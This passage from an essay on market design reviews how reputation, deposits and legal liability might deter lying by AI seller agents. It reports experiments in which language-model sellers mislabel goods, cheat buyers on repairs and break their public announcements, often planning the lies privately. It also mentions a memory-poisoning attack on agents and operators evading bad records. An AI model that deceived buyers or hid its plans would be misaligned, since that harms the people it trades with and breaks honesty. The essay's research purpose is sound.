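Lei and colleagues conclude that the agents target weaknesses where they are least likely to get caught. The wording of the questions may explain much of this pattern. In the question about delayed ratings, the exploitative answer was described as acting dishonestly, and the other answer mentioned future penalties. In the question about the final round, sellers were asked to imagine that their reputation was about to disappear. Honest firms also cut prices to win customers, and sellers in this market couldn't set prices.

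The sellers acted less extremely than their stated reasoning suggested. In the runs that compared reputation with and without deposits, the ten sellers facing reputation alone made 48 low-quality units in the first round. From the second round on, they made a total of only about 10 to 13 per round, including those they advertised truthfully. If all ten had switched fully to low quality in the last round, they would have made 90. Lei and colleagues found that the sellers' reasoning turned more towards deception in rounds 8 to 10, but low-quality production stayed far below that level.

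The amount of deception also varied between experiments. In the runs with the questions, sellers listed an average of 132 low-quality units as high quality, or 26% of everything they listed. In the later comparison, sellers in the same kind of market mislabeled only 46. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which is larger than the effect of deposits in the later comparison.

### Reputation with and without deposits

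In the second kind of market, sellers could also stake a deposit on a claim. If the claim was a lie and a buyer successfully challenged it, the seller lost $2 instead of making a $6 profit. This penalty doesn't depend on future trade, so it should work in the last round as well as in the first.

Deceptive sales averaged 45.8 out of 357 per run with reputation alone and 14.0 out of 462 with deposits. Sellers' combined profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and buyers' combined gain rose from $776 to $1,485. The fall in deception is unlikely to be due to chance, since the difference is about three times its standard error, but that estimate is rough because there were only five runs per condition.

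Only about $127 of the buyers' $709 improvement came from the fall in deceptive sales. Nearly all the rest came from 149 more honest sales of high-quality units. Under reputation alone, sellers left more than a third of their production budgets unspent. They could take only one action per round, so some may have skipped a round of production to reset their records.

The 14 deceptive sales earned sellers $84, or $6 each, so unless the totals omit lost deposits, no liar lost one. Deposits were optional, so the liars probably didn't offer them, and the buyers bought the goods anyway. Agents were still more honest when they could stake money, but they may have been responding to the explanation of penalties in their instructions.

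Lei and colleagues then let sellers talk to each other and posted one of three messages about financial pressure at the start of each run: higher platform fees, price cuts of 18% to 25% by competitors, or an urgent loan payment. The messages did not change the actual costs or prices in the simulation.

| Message to sellers | Deceptive sales, reputation alone | Deceptive sales, with deposits | Buyers' gain, reputation alone | Buyers' gain, with deposits |
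|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 14.0 | $776 | $1,485 |
| Higher fees | 7.4 | 0.0 | $1,432 | $1,584 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 | $1,351 | $1,450 |
| Loan payment | 9.6 | 1.0 | $1,447 | $1,565 |

Deposits made little difference to deception in the price-war case, where the gap of 1.8 sales is well within chance variation. Lei and colleagues suggest that deposits are weakest when pressure squeezes profit margins, which would make sense in a real price war, but margins stayed the same here. The eight remaining lies again earned the full $6 each, so sellers may have kept lying without a deposit.

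More surprisingly, in the column for reputation alone, deceptive sales fell from 45.8 to fewer than 10 in every case with a message, below even the 14.0 in the original market with deposits. Most of the paper indicates that sellers in the original comparison couldn't talk to each other, although one passage says they could. If they couldn't, conversation may have made them more honest, perhaps because they shared plans to sell good products. But every run with conversation also had a pressure message, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Runs with conversation and no message would show how much of the improvement a market could get without deposits. They would also need a newer model than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, because recent models treat a final round so differently.

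## Deposits and liability as alternatives or supplements

Deposits and legal liability can discourage cheating even when a seller will never trade again, because the seller may still have money to lose. A deposit puts some of that money at risk before the sale, while liability lets a cheated buyer claim compensation from the seller's principal afterwards.

### How a deposit deters a lie in a single sale

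Suppose the seller of address lists deposits $8 with the platform when it claims that a list has been checked. The seller gets the money back after a month unless somebody disproves the claim. A buyer whose letters come back can pay $1 to challenge the claim, and if a judge agrees that the list was unchecked, the buyer receives the $8.

An honest sale still earns $4. A lie earns $6 if nobody challenges it and loses $2 if a challenge succeeds. Let p now be the chance of a successful challenge. The lie earns 6 − 8p on average, so honesty pays better once p exceeds 1/4. Lei and colleagues derived the same threshold for their simulated market. The threshold doesn't depend on δ, so the deposit works equally well on an agent whose principal will shut it down an hour later.

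A deposit E deters a lie if g ≤ p·E, where g is the seller's gain from the lie and p is the chance that a buyer successfully challenges it. If buyers successfully challenge only 10% of lies, the list seller must stake at least $20, twice the price of a list. The car seller gained $2,500 by hiding the failing gearbox. With a one-in-four chance of a successful challenge, deterring that lie would take a deposit of $10,000, more than the price of the car.

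A seller with future trade can stake less. If a successful challenge also ruins its record, the condition becomes

g ≤ p·(E + δv/(1−δ)).

With p at 0.3, a list seller with no future trade has to deposit $6.67. If δ is 0.5, its future trade is worth $4, and a deposit of $2.67 is enough. A platform could therefore ask newcomers for large deposits and reduce them as a seller's record grows. An honest newcomer would get its deposit back, but it would not get back a registration fee.

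In *Warranty, Seller Reputation, and Buyer Experience*, Che, Katayama and colleagues found that a warranty raised the auction price of cars on eBay, but by less when the seller had a more established reputation. This fits the idea that guarantees and reputation partly replace each other.

### What a deposit requires

Somebody has to be able to check the claim. A judge can test "at least 95% of these addresses accept mail" on a sample, but has little basis for ruling on "a high-quality list."

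A challenge must also be worthwhile for the buyer. With an $8 deposit and a $1 fee, a buyer expects to profit from a challenge if they think the claim has more than a one-in-eight chance of being false. A buyer holding a pile of returned letters is nearly certain that the claim is false, and gains $7 by challenging it.

Credence goods are harder because the buyer has no evidence like the returned letters. Suppose buyers can't tell whether a security audit is worthless, but a judge can, and the payoffs are the same as for the lists. If fewer than one audit in eight is worthless, challenging loses money on average, so buyers stop and lying becomes safe. Above that share, every buyer challenges and lying becomes unprofitable. In equilibrium, one in eight sellers lies and buyers challenge a quarter of all claims. Raising the deposit to $80 would cut the share of lies to one in 80, but honest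 auditors would have to stake ten times as much.

The judge must be reasonably accurate. If an honest seller loses its deposit to a wrongful challenge with probability w, honesty earns 4 − 8w, and the threshold becomes p − w > 1/4. With a 5% chance of a wrongful loss, honest sellers lose an average of 40 cents per list, and the judge has to catch more than 30% of lies. The judge also shouldn't profit from the verdict, as a platform could if it decided the cases and kept forfeited deposits.

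Finally, sellers need capital to fund deposits. A seller with $60 can supply ten lists that cost $6 each and earn $40 a round. If it must also stake $8 on each list until the round ends, it can supply only four and earns $16. A fast AI seller would need a separate deposit for every open sale, because one $8 deposit can't deter lies in 100 sales at once. Lei and colleagues note that if deposits came out of the production budget in their market, the profit from honest high-quality goods would shrink towards what sellers could earn from honest low-quality ones.

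### Why staked claims might separate truth from lies

In the schemes discussed so far, the platform requires the deposit. Van Alstyne (2022) argues in *Free Speech, Platforms, and the Fake News Problem* that a voluntary deposit can work too. He wrote mainly about political advertising and misinformation, but he also had product claims in mind.

He argues that an author who knows a claim is false won't want to stake money on it, but one who knows it is true can do so for free, because the money comes back. So only true claims will carry deposits. The audience can then treat a missing deposit as a sign that the author is probably lying, since an honest author would have had no reason to withhold one.

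The rest of his proposal is about enforcement. Anyone can challenge a claim and win the deposit, which gives strangers a reason to look for lies. The challenge fee discourages frivolous cases and pays for the judging. A random sample of peers judges each challenge, because liars would find it harder to discredit a changing jury than a permanent panel. The deposit should equal the expected harm from the lie, and it should rise if people keep paying it and lying.

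Deposits deter lying in Lei and colleagues' equilibrium because buyers refuse any claim of high quality without a deposit and challenge every staked product that disappoints them. Liars lose $2 if they stake money and find no buyer if they don't. Honest sellers of good products must also stake money to sell anything. If buyers purchase unstaked goods anyway, as they did in the simulation, liars can avoid the penalty by leaving out the deposit.

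The claim that honest authors can stake for free is the weakest step in the argument. Staking ties up their capital and exposes them to the risk of a wrongful verdict. A small honest seller that can't afford this will look like a liar, much as the owners of uninspected cars seemed to be hiding a bad report. An honest car seller that relied on a careless mechanic would also lose its deposit.

Some liars will still stake a deposit. If the chance of a successful challenge is only 10%, a seller who lies about a list and stakes a deposit on the claim earns $5.20 on average, more than from an honest sale. AEI, an American think tank, notes that a falsely guaranteed claim may seem more credible until somebody challenges it. A deposit that is too small could therefore help liars.

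Sellers can also mislead with claims that are literally true. Van Alstyne would refund half the deposit for a half-truth, using the sliding scales that fact-checkers already apply. But a half refund halves the penalty, so in the list example the threshold for p would rise from 1/4 to 1/2 unless the deposit doubled.

Deposits are harder to use against omission, because a deposit covers only what the seller has claimed. The car seller could truthfully stake money on the engine and the tyres without mentioning the gearbox. A platform could ask it to stake money on a further statement, "I know of no other serious fault." A challenger would then have to prove what the seller knew, which again requires logs or a mechanic who is willing to talk.

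### A business that sold guarantees

Hayes-Roth (2013), in *Truth Seal Corp. Obituary*, describes a company he started in 2011 to sell guarantees of this kind, which would let firms back their public claims with a cash bond. The company first tested the idea by guaranteeing some claims itself. When a claim was bogus, people on the internet quickly found it and paid to challenge it, attracted by a return of 15 to 1.

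Every business the company approached declined to take part. They felt no pressure from competitors to guarantee anything, and thought a bond would expose them to needless challenges. A second version let groups of people fund a bounty on a claim together, but few joined, and carefully worded claims were hard to refute. The company closed in 2013.

Hayes-Roth made only limited efforts to sell the seals, so this is modest evidence against deposits. But it suggests that sellers won't offer deposits until buyers start to avoid sellers who don't. AI buyers could start doing so quickly if many principals instructed them to prefer staked claims.

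### Human buyers and automated sellers

*Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) tested deposits in an experiment with 250 people and about 5,000 rounds of advertised sales. It reports that staked claims limited deceptive strategies. Lei and colleagues describe the sellers as language models facing human buyers.

*Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), a working paper by the same researchers, gives details for a sample of the same size, but its sellers were seven simple bots that followed programmed strategies. One was always honest and always staked money, one always cheated, and another was honest until the last round. The two papers may describe the same data or two versions of the experiment. The figures below, which come from the working paper, are better evidence about human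 buyers than about AI sellers.

The researchers assigned 125 Americans to a market with ratings alone and another 125 to a market with ratings and optional deposits. Each person played up to seven rounds, choosing at most three of seven products in each. Every advertisement claimed high quality. Sellers could change their brand for free at the end of a round, which erased their ratings. In the market with deposits, buyers also saw which claims carried a deposit and how many challenges each brand had lost.

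The deposit was 8 units of game money, and a staked product sold for 12 instead of 10.

| Sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, no deposit | 4 | 4 |
| High quality, with deposit | 6 | 2 |
| Low quality sold as high, no deposit | 8 | −4 |
| Low quality sold as high, with deposit, after a successful challenge | 2 | 2, before the challenge fee |

A staked lie earned 10 − 8p, so it earned less than a staked honest sale only if p exceeded 1/2. The researchers used a judge that was always right. Their formula for the smallest deposit is stricter than deterrence requires, because it makes a lie lose money outright, when the lie only has to earn less than honesty does.

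A product backed by a deposit sold 0.31 more units per round than one without a deposit in the same market, after adjusting for ratings. One extra point of net rating (positive ratings minus negative ones) added 0.16 units. The researchers conclude that deposits are nearly twice as effective as reputation, but this compares a deposit with a single extra point. Two more positive ratings would have raised sales about as much as a deposit.

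In the same regression, unstaked products sold 0.19 fewer units than products in the market without deposits. A staked product therefore sold only about 0.12 more units than it would have if deposits hadn't existed. Most of the 0.31-unit gap came from weaker sales of unstaked products. Van Alstyne's argument implies this result if buyers distrust products without a deposit, but buyers who spent more on staked products also had less money left for the others.

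Deposits also helped sellers find their first customer sooner. A staked product made its first sale 3.3 rounds earlier than an unstaked one in the same market, and about 1.8 rounds earlier than a product in the market without deposits. That could matter to an AI seller with no record.

Buyers gained less overall than buyers in the market with ratings alone, and total sales were 11.4% lower. The researchers attribute this largely to the 20% higher price, since buyers had the same budget in both markets. Some buyers also lost money by challenging true claims in the hope of a payout. The draft states that false claims became less common, but a note in the text marks this finding as needing a statistical test.

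### Buyer protection on eBay and Eachnet

On large marketplaces, the platform often provides the guarantee instead of the seller. *Reputation and Regulations* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2016) examined what happened when eBay added buyer protection to a market where good sellers already carried a reputation badge. The premium buyers paid for the badge fell, as one would expect if they had less to fear from a seller without one. Sellers improved their quality, and low-quality sellers left at a higher rate. The researchers estimated that the change made the market more efficient.

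This may not happen everywhere. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013) studied the early years of Eachnet, a Chinese equivalent of eBay. In their model, buyer protection makes buyers more trusting, which can attract dishonest sellers and lead them to cheat more. The Eachnet data fitted the model, as evaluations were less favourable where protection was stronger.

The two results are compatible because a guarantee brings in more trusting customers, which makes lying more attractive, but may also make the liar pay. If a platform refunds a cheated buyer from its own funds without recovering the money from the seller, the seller loses nothing and g stays the same. A platform for AI agents that wants to deter lies as well as compensate buyers should charge each refund to the seller responsible.

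### Holding the principal liable

An AI agent has no money of its own, so if a buyer sues over a false claim, somebody else has to pay. Van Alstyne draws on an older principle in law and economics that when bargaining is impractical, liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. Having 100,000 people check the same advertisement is wasteful when the publisher could check it once.

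The party that can prevent errors in an address list at the lowest cost is usually the principal, because it can have the agent check the list before selling it. If the agent is rented, that party may be the agent's developer. Van Alstyne's rule for advertising makes the publisher liable unless the author stakes money on the claim, in which case the author becomes liable instead. In a market of agents, this rule would give the platform a strong reason to demand deposits or identify its sellers.

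Liability deters a lie if g ≤ p·A, where g is the gain from the lie, p is the chance that the principal has to pay damages, and A is the amount. For small sales, p may be tiny. Suppose 60% of buyers notice that a list was unchecked, half of them can identify the principal, and one in ten of those sues and wins. Then p is 3%, and damages would have to be about $67 to deter a lie that gains $2 on a $10 list. Making the seller refund only the $10 would have little effect. Cases over a $2,500 gearbox are more likely to reach a court. A consumer agency could also combine thousands of small claims, and an AI seller's saved messages would make it easy to find everyone who received the same lie.

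To identify the principal, a buyer needs a link from the agent to a person or company that a court can reach. An ERC-8004 token may lead only to a blockchain address with no legal name attached. A platform could verify principals when they register and keep their names sealed until a judge orders disclosure. That would protect privacy better than a public list, since most sales never lead to a dispute. The platform would also need a dated record of who controlled each agent, since an agent's name can be transferred.

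A principal can still limit its losses by running the agent through a company with almost no assets. If the company keeps $100 in its account and pays out its profits every night, a buyer who wins $2,500 in court will probably collect only $100. Compulsory insurance would help, and the insurer might charge less for agents it had tested. A deposit avoids the problem because the platform already holds the money.

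Liability works poorly for credence goods, because a buyer who never learns of the harm won't sue. A garage that replaces a sound gearbox returns a car that runs well, so its customer may have no reason to suspect anything. Even when the buyer discovers harm, such as a break-in by hackers a year after a software security audit, they can't easily tell whether the auditor was careless or the attackers found a flaw that a careful auditor would also have missed. Making auditors pay for every break-in would punish good ones for bad luck. If they pay only for careless work, someone must establish what the auditor did, perhaps by examining its logs or repeating the audit.

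### How the three remedies compare

| | Reputation | Deposit | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What somebody must observe | Past conduct under a name, at least through complaints | That a staked claim was false | That the claim was false, what the buyer lost and who the principal is |
| Whether it needs a lasting identity | Yes | No | No lasting name, but a principal that a court can find later |
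| Most that a lie can cost the seller | Its future trade | The deposit | The damages, up to what the principal can pay |
| Who bears the cost if an honest seller gets the blame | The seller, through lost sales | The seller, through a lost deposit | The principal or its insurer, through damages and legal fees |
| Who bears the cost if a lie goes unpunished | The cheated buyer and later buyers | The cheated buyer, who may also lose the challenge fee | The cheated buyer, who may also have legal costs |

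Of the three, reputation depends most on identifying the agent but requires the least proof. A judge normally has to decide whether a particular claim was false before confiscating a deposit or awarding damages. A registry can act on a pattern of complaints, so it can penalize the deniable lies that Tergiman and Villeval's managers told, which a deposit would leave unpunished. But a pattern takes many sales to appear, so reputation is of little use against an agent that sells one car and disappears.

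## Whether AI sellers and buyers respond to reputation

A reputation penalty works only if buyers read the record and avoid sellers who lied, and somebody on the seller's side acts differently to avoid losing that trade. The deterrence condition assumes both. Hu and colleagues argue that language-model agents don't fit these assumptions, and that reputation is therefore the wrong way to govern them.

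### The case against giving agents a reputation

According to Hu and colleagues, a reputation system has eight preconditions:

- an identity that lasts from one deal to the next
- past behaviour that predicts future behaviour
- repeated dealings with the same trader
- memory, both in the trader and in the community
- conduct that outsiders can observe
- a trader that experiences a bad reputation as a cost
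- new identities that are expensive to get
- onlookers who learn from seeing others punished

They trace all eight preconditions to the human body, which persists, suffers and can't be copied easily. Agents have no body, and four of their features undermine these preconditions.

| Feature | What an operator can do | What it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceable parts | Swap the model, instructions or tools behind an unchanged name | Lasting identity and predictable behaviour |
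| Switchable personas | Give the same model a different character with a new prompt | Predictable behaviour, and repeated dealings with the same trader |
| Detachable memory | Delete the agent's notes about a punishment | Memory and sensitivity to loss |
| Easy copying | Delete a punished agent and start an identical one in seconds | Costly identity, and any lasting effect of a ban |

Using a model doesn't change its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. An agent that reads about its punishment may apologize, but it loses the lesson when the operator clears the text it is working from. Stored notes are a poor substitute because other people can edit them. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories in agents just by sending them queries, with a 98.2% success rate.

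Hu and colleagues compare rating an agent to giving a credit score to someone with dissociative identity disorder, whose separate personality states may not remember what the others did. Courts have never settled who is responsible in such cases. They expect agent scores to do harm, because buyers will trust highly rated agents with more important tasks and operators will be able to use the scores to avoid responsibility.

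Several of these problems also affect human sellers. An eBay seller could cheaply switch to a new name, and fees, deposits and verified principals help in both cases. Hu and colleagues concede that large deposits could make fake identities unprofitable, but count this as economic regulation rather than reputation. Two of their objections are more specific to AI: an agent may not care about a penalty, and the agent behind a name may change.

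### Penalties for agents that don't care

Reputation can keep a seller's agent honest even if the agent doesn't care about a bad record, as long as its principal does. In the deterrence condition, both the gain from a lie and the loss of trade go to the principal. When buyers leave the seller of address lists, its principal loses $4 a round and can respond by rewriting the agent's instructions or renting a different agent. Similarly, a company's owners lose money when customers stop trusting its name.

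Hu and colleagues anticipate the comparison with companies and reply that a company's reputation ultimately rests on people, since shareholders lose wealth, executives face prosecution and employees lose jobs. This is true, but most AI sellers also have people behind them who keep the profits. The reply supports tying an agent's record to those people, and does not settle whether the agent itself must be able to suffer.

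Hu and colleagues have a stronger answer to the objection that we could just hold the operator accountable. They accept that this works for today's commercial services, which have identifiable operators. But as agents hire other agents, the person at the end of the chain may take the blame for decisions they barely understood or controlled. Eventually, some agents may have no principal at all, such as abandoned agents that keep running or agents that control their own wallets and pay for their computing. Hu and colleagues believe the market is heading this way and cite working examples, but they don't estimate how much trade such agents do.

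Long chains weaken the penalty but don't remove it. A principal that repeatedly loses customers because of a supplier can drop that supplier, even without finding out what the supplier did wrong. If an agent has no principal, there may be nobody to respond, and the record can help only if buyers use it to choose other sellers.

Reputation can still protect buyers when it doesn't change how sellers behave. Suppose half of all list sellers always check their addresses, half never do, and nothing will change either group. The registry records 30% of lies, and buyers permanently shun any seller with a recorded lie. A dishonest seller then sells an average of 3.3 unchecked lists before buyers leave. If it would otherwise have sold 100, the registry prevents about 97% of its bad sales. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in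 its tests of CARP. The penalty barely changed what merchants wrote until they received a note telling them to reconsider, but badly rated merchants still reached fewer buyers.

Selection of this kind still requires honest sellers for buyers to turn to, and names that dishonest sellers can't cheaply replace.

Fixed weights also don't prevent an agent from responding to its reputation within a task, because an operator can put the agent's score and sales history into its instructions before every decision. Hu and colleagues cite RepuNet, a reputation system for groups of language-model agents that worked in an experiment with persistent identities and stable configurations. They take this to confirm that reputation works when its preconditions hold, but argue that an open market won't meet them.

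### When the agent behind a name changes

Hu and colleagues' best argument is that a name can stay the same while everything behind it changes. Suppose ListCheck has 198 good reports and 2 bad ones, and on Monday its operator switches to a cheaper model that skips the checking. Its score under the beta rule is 0.985, and after ten bad reports in a row it will still be 0.94. The registry may eventually punish the principal, but until then ListCheck's score misleads every buyer who relies on it.

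Hu and colleagues propose "configuration binding", which would cryptographically link an agent's identity to its exact model, prompt, tools and memory. Any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. An operator could prove, without revealing trade secrets, that it hadn't changed the agent.

If the automatic reset applies to bad records too, a seller could whitewash a ruined record by changing one word of its prompt. An honest seller would lose a good record by installing a security fix, so it might put off the fix. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't settled how small a change should trigger a reset. If stored memory is part of the configuration, for example, an agent that takes notes would count as a new agent after every sale.

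It would be better to keep the old reports and show buyers when the agent changed. *Traxia* (2026), a design for scientific publishing by AI agents, gives each agent a version history that records its model's lineage, updates and fine-tuning (further training for a particular use). Each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can change the history unnoticed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that model developers announce material changes, such as fine-tuning or a capability upgrade, and that businesses using the model then renew the agent's credentials. Trivial edits would not need announcing, but somebody still has to decide which changes are material.

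Buyers could then use old reports without trusting them completely. Suppose that after ListCheck announces its new model, a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that the model will behave like the old one. If it doesn't, the buyer knows no more about it than about a newcomer and considers every rate of good sales equally likely. ListCheck's score then falls from 0.985 to 0.74, and the next report will change it a great deal.

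| | If ListCheck hasn't changed | If it has announced a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the next report | 0.985 | 0.74 |
| Score after one good report | 0.985 | 0.88 |
| Score after one bad report | 0.980 | 0.35 |

An honest seller recovers much of its standing after one sale, while a seller that has started to cut corners loses most of its standing after one recorded lie. The second seller's larger penalty depends on buyers knowing that its behavior has changed.

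A dishonest operator won't want to announce a change for the worse. If the registry counts a false version history as misrepresentation, the operator risks an additional penalty, but somebody has to catch the lie. Cryptographic proof would help where it's practical. A registry could also send agents the same test questions every week and look for sudden changes in their answers, though an operator might recognise the tests. Some operators will break the rule innocently because their model provider has updated the model without telling them.

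Even with a perfect version history, buyers can't tell when a principal has given an unchanged agent new instructions, unless the history includes those instructions. A new version is a reason for buyers to reassess the agent's honesty, but they can't tell from the history whether it is less honest than the old one.

### Rating the model, the agent or the principal

A registry could attach a report to the model, to the agent built on it, or to the principal that the agent works for.

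| What the registry rates | What buyers learn | Who loses from a bad rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version of a model | How agents built on it tend to behave | The model's developer and everyone who uses it | Two sellers may give the same model very different instructions |
| An agent: the model with its instructions, tools and memory | How this seller will probably behave until it changes | The principal, unless it can replace the agent cheaply | The agent may be short-lived |
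| A principal | How well the firm chooses and supervises its agents | The principal | One firm may run both good and bad agents |

Rating the models that agents run on would produce evidence quickly. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index in which most agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a model's rating could combine reports about thousands of sellers. Buyers could then use that rating to judge a brand-new agent. But each seller would face only a tiny penalty for lying. If 10,000 sellers share a model, one seller's lie hardly moves the model's score, and the other 9,999 share the penalty. Akerlof described the same problem in markets where buyers judge every seller by one statistic. The model's developer, however, has a reason to protect the shared score and could refuse service to sellers who lie.

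Many existing systems rate something closer to an address than to a model. Cairn, the service that Chard and colleagues built, files each report under an identifier that the reviewer supplies, and merges small variations in spelling so that a service's record isn't split by accident. The identifier doesn't show which model the service runs, but Cairn forgets old reports quickly, which limits the damage when the model changes.

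A bad record deters misconduct only if it attaches to someone who can't abandon it. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) makes this argument about agents without a verified principal, whose controllers can escape a bad record by whitewashing, or starting over under a new identity. The same reasoning applies to raters. Xiong and colleagues recommend that ERC-8004 limit each principal's influence on a score, because a principal can get around a limit on each address by using many addresses. They suggest grouping reviewers whose money comes from the same source.

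No single level of record serves every purpose, so a registry that counts lies against the principal, as it should for short-lived agents, could also record the agent and model version for each sale. A change of model would then make a buyer's estimate of the next list's quality less certain, but a lie would stay on the principal's record.

### GPT-5.1 as seller and buyer

Experiments can test whether AI traders respond to a record. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub had GPT-5.1 play every seller and buyer in a market for a credence good, which works like car repair. Each of four buyers has a problem that is equally likely to be major or minor, and only the four sellers can tell which. A full repair costs the seller $6 and fixes either problem, while a minor repair costs $2 and fixes only a minor one. A fixed problem is worth $10 to the buyer.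 Buyers must choose a seller by its two posted prices before the diagnosis. A buyer who stays out of the market keeps $1.60.

A seller can cheat by doing a minor repair on a major problem (undertreatment), doing a full repair on a minor problem (overtreatment), or billing for a full repair after doing a minor one (overcharging). Erlei and Meub compared a market without rules to one with verifiability, where buyers can see which repair they got and so can't be overcharged, and one with liability, where the seller must fix the problem. They gave some sellers no stated goal and told others to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or to maximise the two sides' combined payoff.

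They first ran 50 single-round markets for each combination. Without rules, buyers bought only from sellers maximising the combined payoff, who charged very little. With liability, all the buyers took part.

Under verifiability, buyers don't seem to have judged offers by working out what each seller stood to gain. Profit-maximising sellers charged about $5 for a minor repair and $9 for a full one. They made $3 on either, so they had no financial reason to choose the wrong repair, yet no buyer came to them. Sellers without a stated goal charged about $4 and $7, which gave them $2 on a minor repair and only $1 on a full one. Every buyer came to these sellers, although a seller that followed its margins would do only minor repairs and leave buyers with $1 on average, less than they got by staying home. Avoiding the profit-maximising sellers still turned out to be wise, because those sellers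 mostly planned to cheat anyway.

Erlei and Meub then ran 16-round markets, 15 for each combination, leaving out liability. In half of them, each seller kept the same label throughout, so a buyer could remember which sellers had treated it badly. In the other half, the labels changed every round. Prices fell as sellers competed, and by the fourth round most buyers were taking part. The table shows the results without rules, next to those from an earlier experiment with people by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. In the last column, 0% means that traders earned no more in total than if every buyer had stayed out, and 100% means that they earned the most they could have together.

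| Sellers | Undertreatment, without → with reputation | Overcharging, without → with reputation | Possible gains achieved, without → with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% → 64% | 79% → 62% | 13% → 14% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 100% → 87% | 62% → 100% | 47% → 78% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% → 100% | 99% → 95% | 50% → 19% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% → 5% | 4% → 21% | 89% → 85% |
| GPT-5.1, combined payoff | 6% → 3% | 7% → 7% | 87% → 85% |

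Instructions had a far larger effect than reputation. Telling sellers to care about fairness or the combined payoff nearly eliminated undertreatment, while letting buyers recognise sellers reduced it by at most 13 percentage points. In a separate analysis of what sellers intended to do for every possible customer, reputation reduced undertreatment by about 6 points among sellers with no stated goal. Reputation's effect on overcharging is unclear, because overcharging was slightly lower with reputation in that analysis but much higher in the table. Among sellers told to care about fairness, reputation increased overtreatment by about 22 points.

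Reputation raised buyers' combined earnings over the 16 rounds from $103 to $184 when sellers had no stated goal, but lowered them from $160 to $55 when sellers maximised their own payoff. In the second case, buyers would have made $102 by never entering the market. Buyers kept coming back as long as prices were low, even though a buyer whose major problem remained unfixed could see this in its own payoff and could see which seller was responsible. Buyers also clustered at the same sellers, with an average of about three at each seller that had any, compared with 1.5 in the experiment with people.

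Each buyer saw only how sellers had treated it, so this experiment did not test a public registry. A seller that cheated one buyer risked losing that buyer but kept its chances with the other three. The market also had a known end after round 16, so Erlei and Meub predicted by backward induction that reputation would have no effect on selfish traders. A small effect in these conditions is not evidence that a shared record would fail in a market without a known end. It's also unclear how other models would behave.

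The buyers' attention to price is more worrying for a registry, because adding other buyers' reports may not help if buyers choose the cheapest offer whatever the seller did last time. Buyers in the simulated used-car market also made little systematic use of visible scores, though training slightly improved one buyer's detection of deceptive sellers. A principal could address this by having ordinary software remove badly rated sellers before the buyer's agent sees any prices.

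### Records and announcements in repeated games

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a shared record. Six language models played four games in which everyone gains from cooperation but each player gains more by cheating. In the reputation condition, players met a new partner each round, saw the partner's last three rounds, and had an 80% chance of playing another round. They were told to maximise their own points.

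In one of the games, the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both cooperated earned 2 points each, and two who both cheated earned 1 each. A player who cheated a cooperator earned 3, an immediate gain of 1 point over cooperating. If later partners responded by cheating that player for the three rounds its record stayed visible, it would lose about 1.95 points on average. Cooperating could therefore earn more points than cheating, but the models achieved little cooperation. The table gives average payoffs across all four games on a scale from 0% (everybody cheats) to 100% (everybody cooperates).

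| Condition | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Single game | 7% |
| New partners, with each partner's record | 32% |
| New partners, with the records of the partner's own past partners too | 23% |
| Same partner every round | 59% |
| A mediator that players can let choose for them | 70% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues also found that when a partner had just cheated, the models cheated in return 80% to 100% of the time, which is the punishment that a registry needs. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. In a market where sellers can change their names, such buyers would give even honest sellers a reason to drop a good record and start again under a new name.

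Unlike buyers with a registry, players in these games couldn't choose their partners, so they could punish a cheat only by cheating it in return. Kandori's work suggests that fuller records should help in that case. Fuller records didn't improve the result here, but the gap between the two averages is smaller than their uncertainty.

Selection might eventually favour models that handle reputation well. Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models earn more, and payoffs with a fixed partner rose from 59% to 99%. They couldn't run this calculation for reputation because it requires separate payoffs for each match-up, which their results with changing partners didn't provide.

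Lying takes one more step than cheating in these games, because the agent has to say it will do something it doesn't intend to do. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for lying in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do and then acted. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and scored the others for trustworthiness, and those scores appeared in its next private planning prompt.

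How often agents broke their word depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 did so 97% of the time in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, and 15% of the time in one where everyone's reward depended on the least effort anyone made. Claude ranged from 0% to 62% and Llama from 10% to 99%. In the games with the most broken announcements, over 90% of the deviations already appeared in the agent's private plan. A seller that plans a lie could in principle first consider the trade it would lose, so reputation might deter it. But Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

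Some broken announcements helped the other players rather than exploiting them. In the restaurant game, each diner gains by ordering an expensive meal, but they all do better if everyone orders a cheap one. Llama agents playing together usually announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, and they earned more than GPT-5.2 agents did. A registry that counted every broken announcement would have penalised the Llama agents for being more generous than they promised.

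Some agents adjusted quickly. In the restaurant game, Claude broke every announcement in the first round but only 6% in the second, after it had seen the results. The rate later rose to between 12% and 28%. An agent with fixed weights can therefore change its behaviour in response to a record in its prompt, as long as the operator keeps the record there. Shi and colleagues note that the change could be a reaction to the prompt's wording rather than strategic learning.

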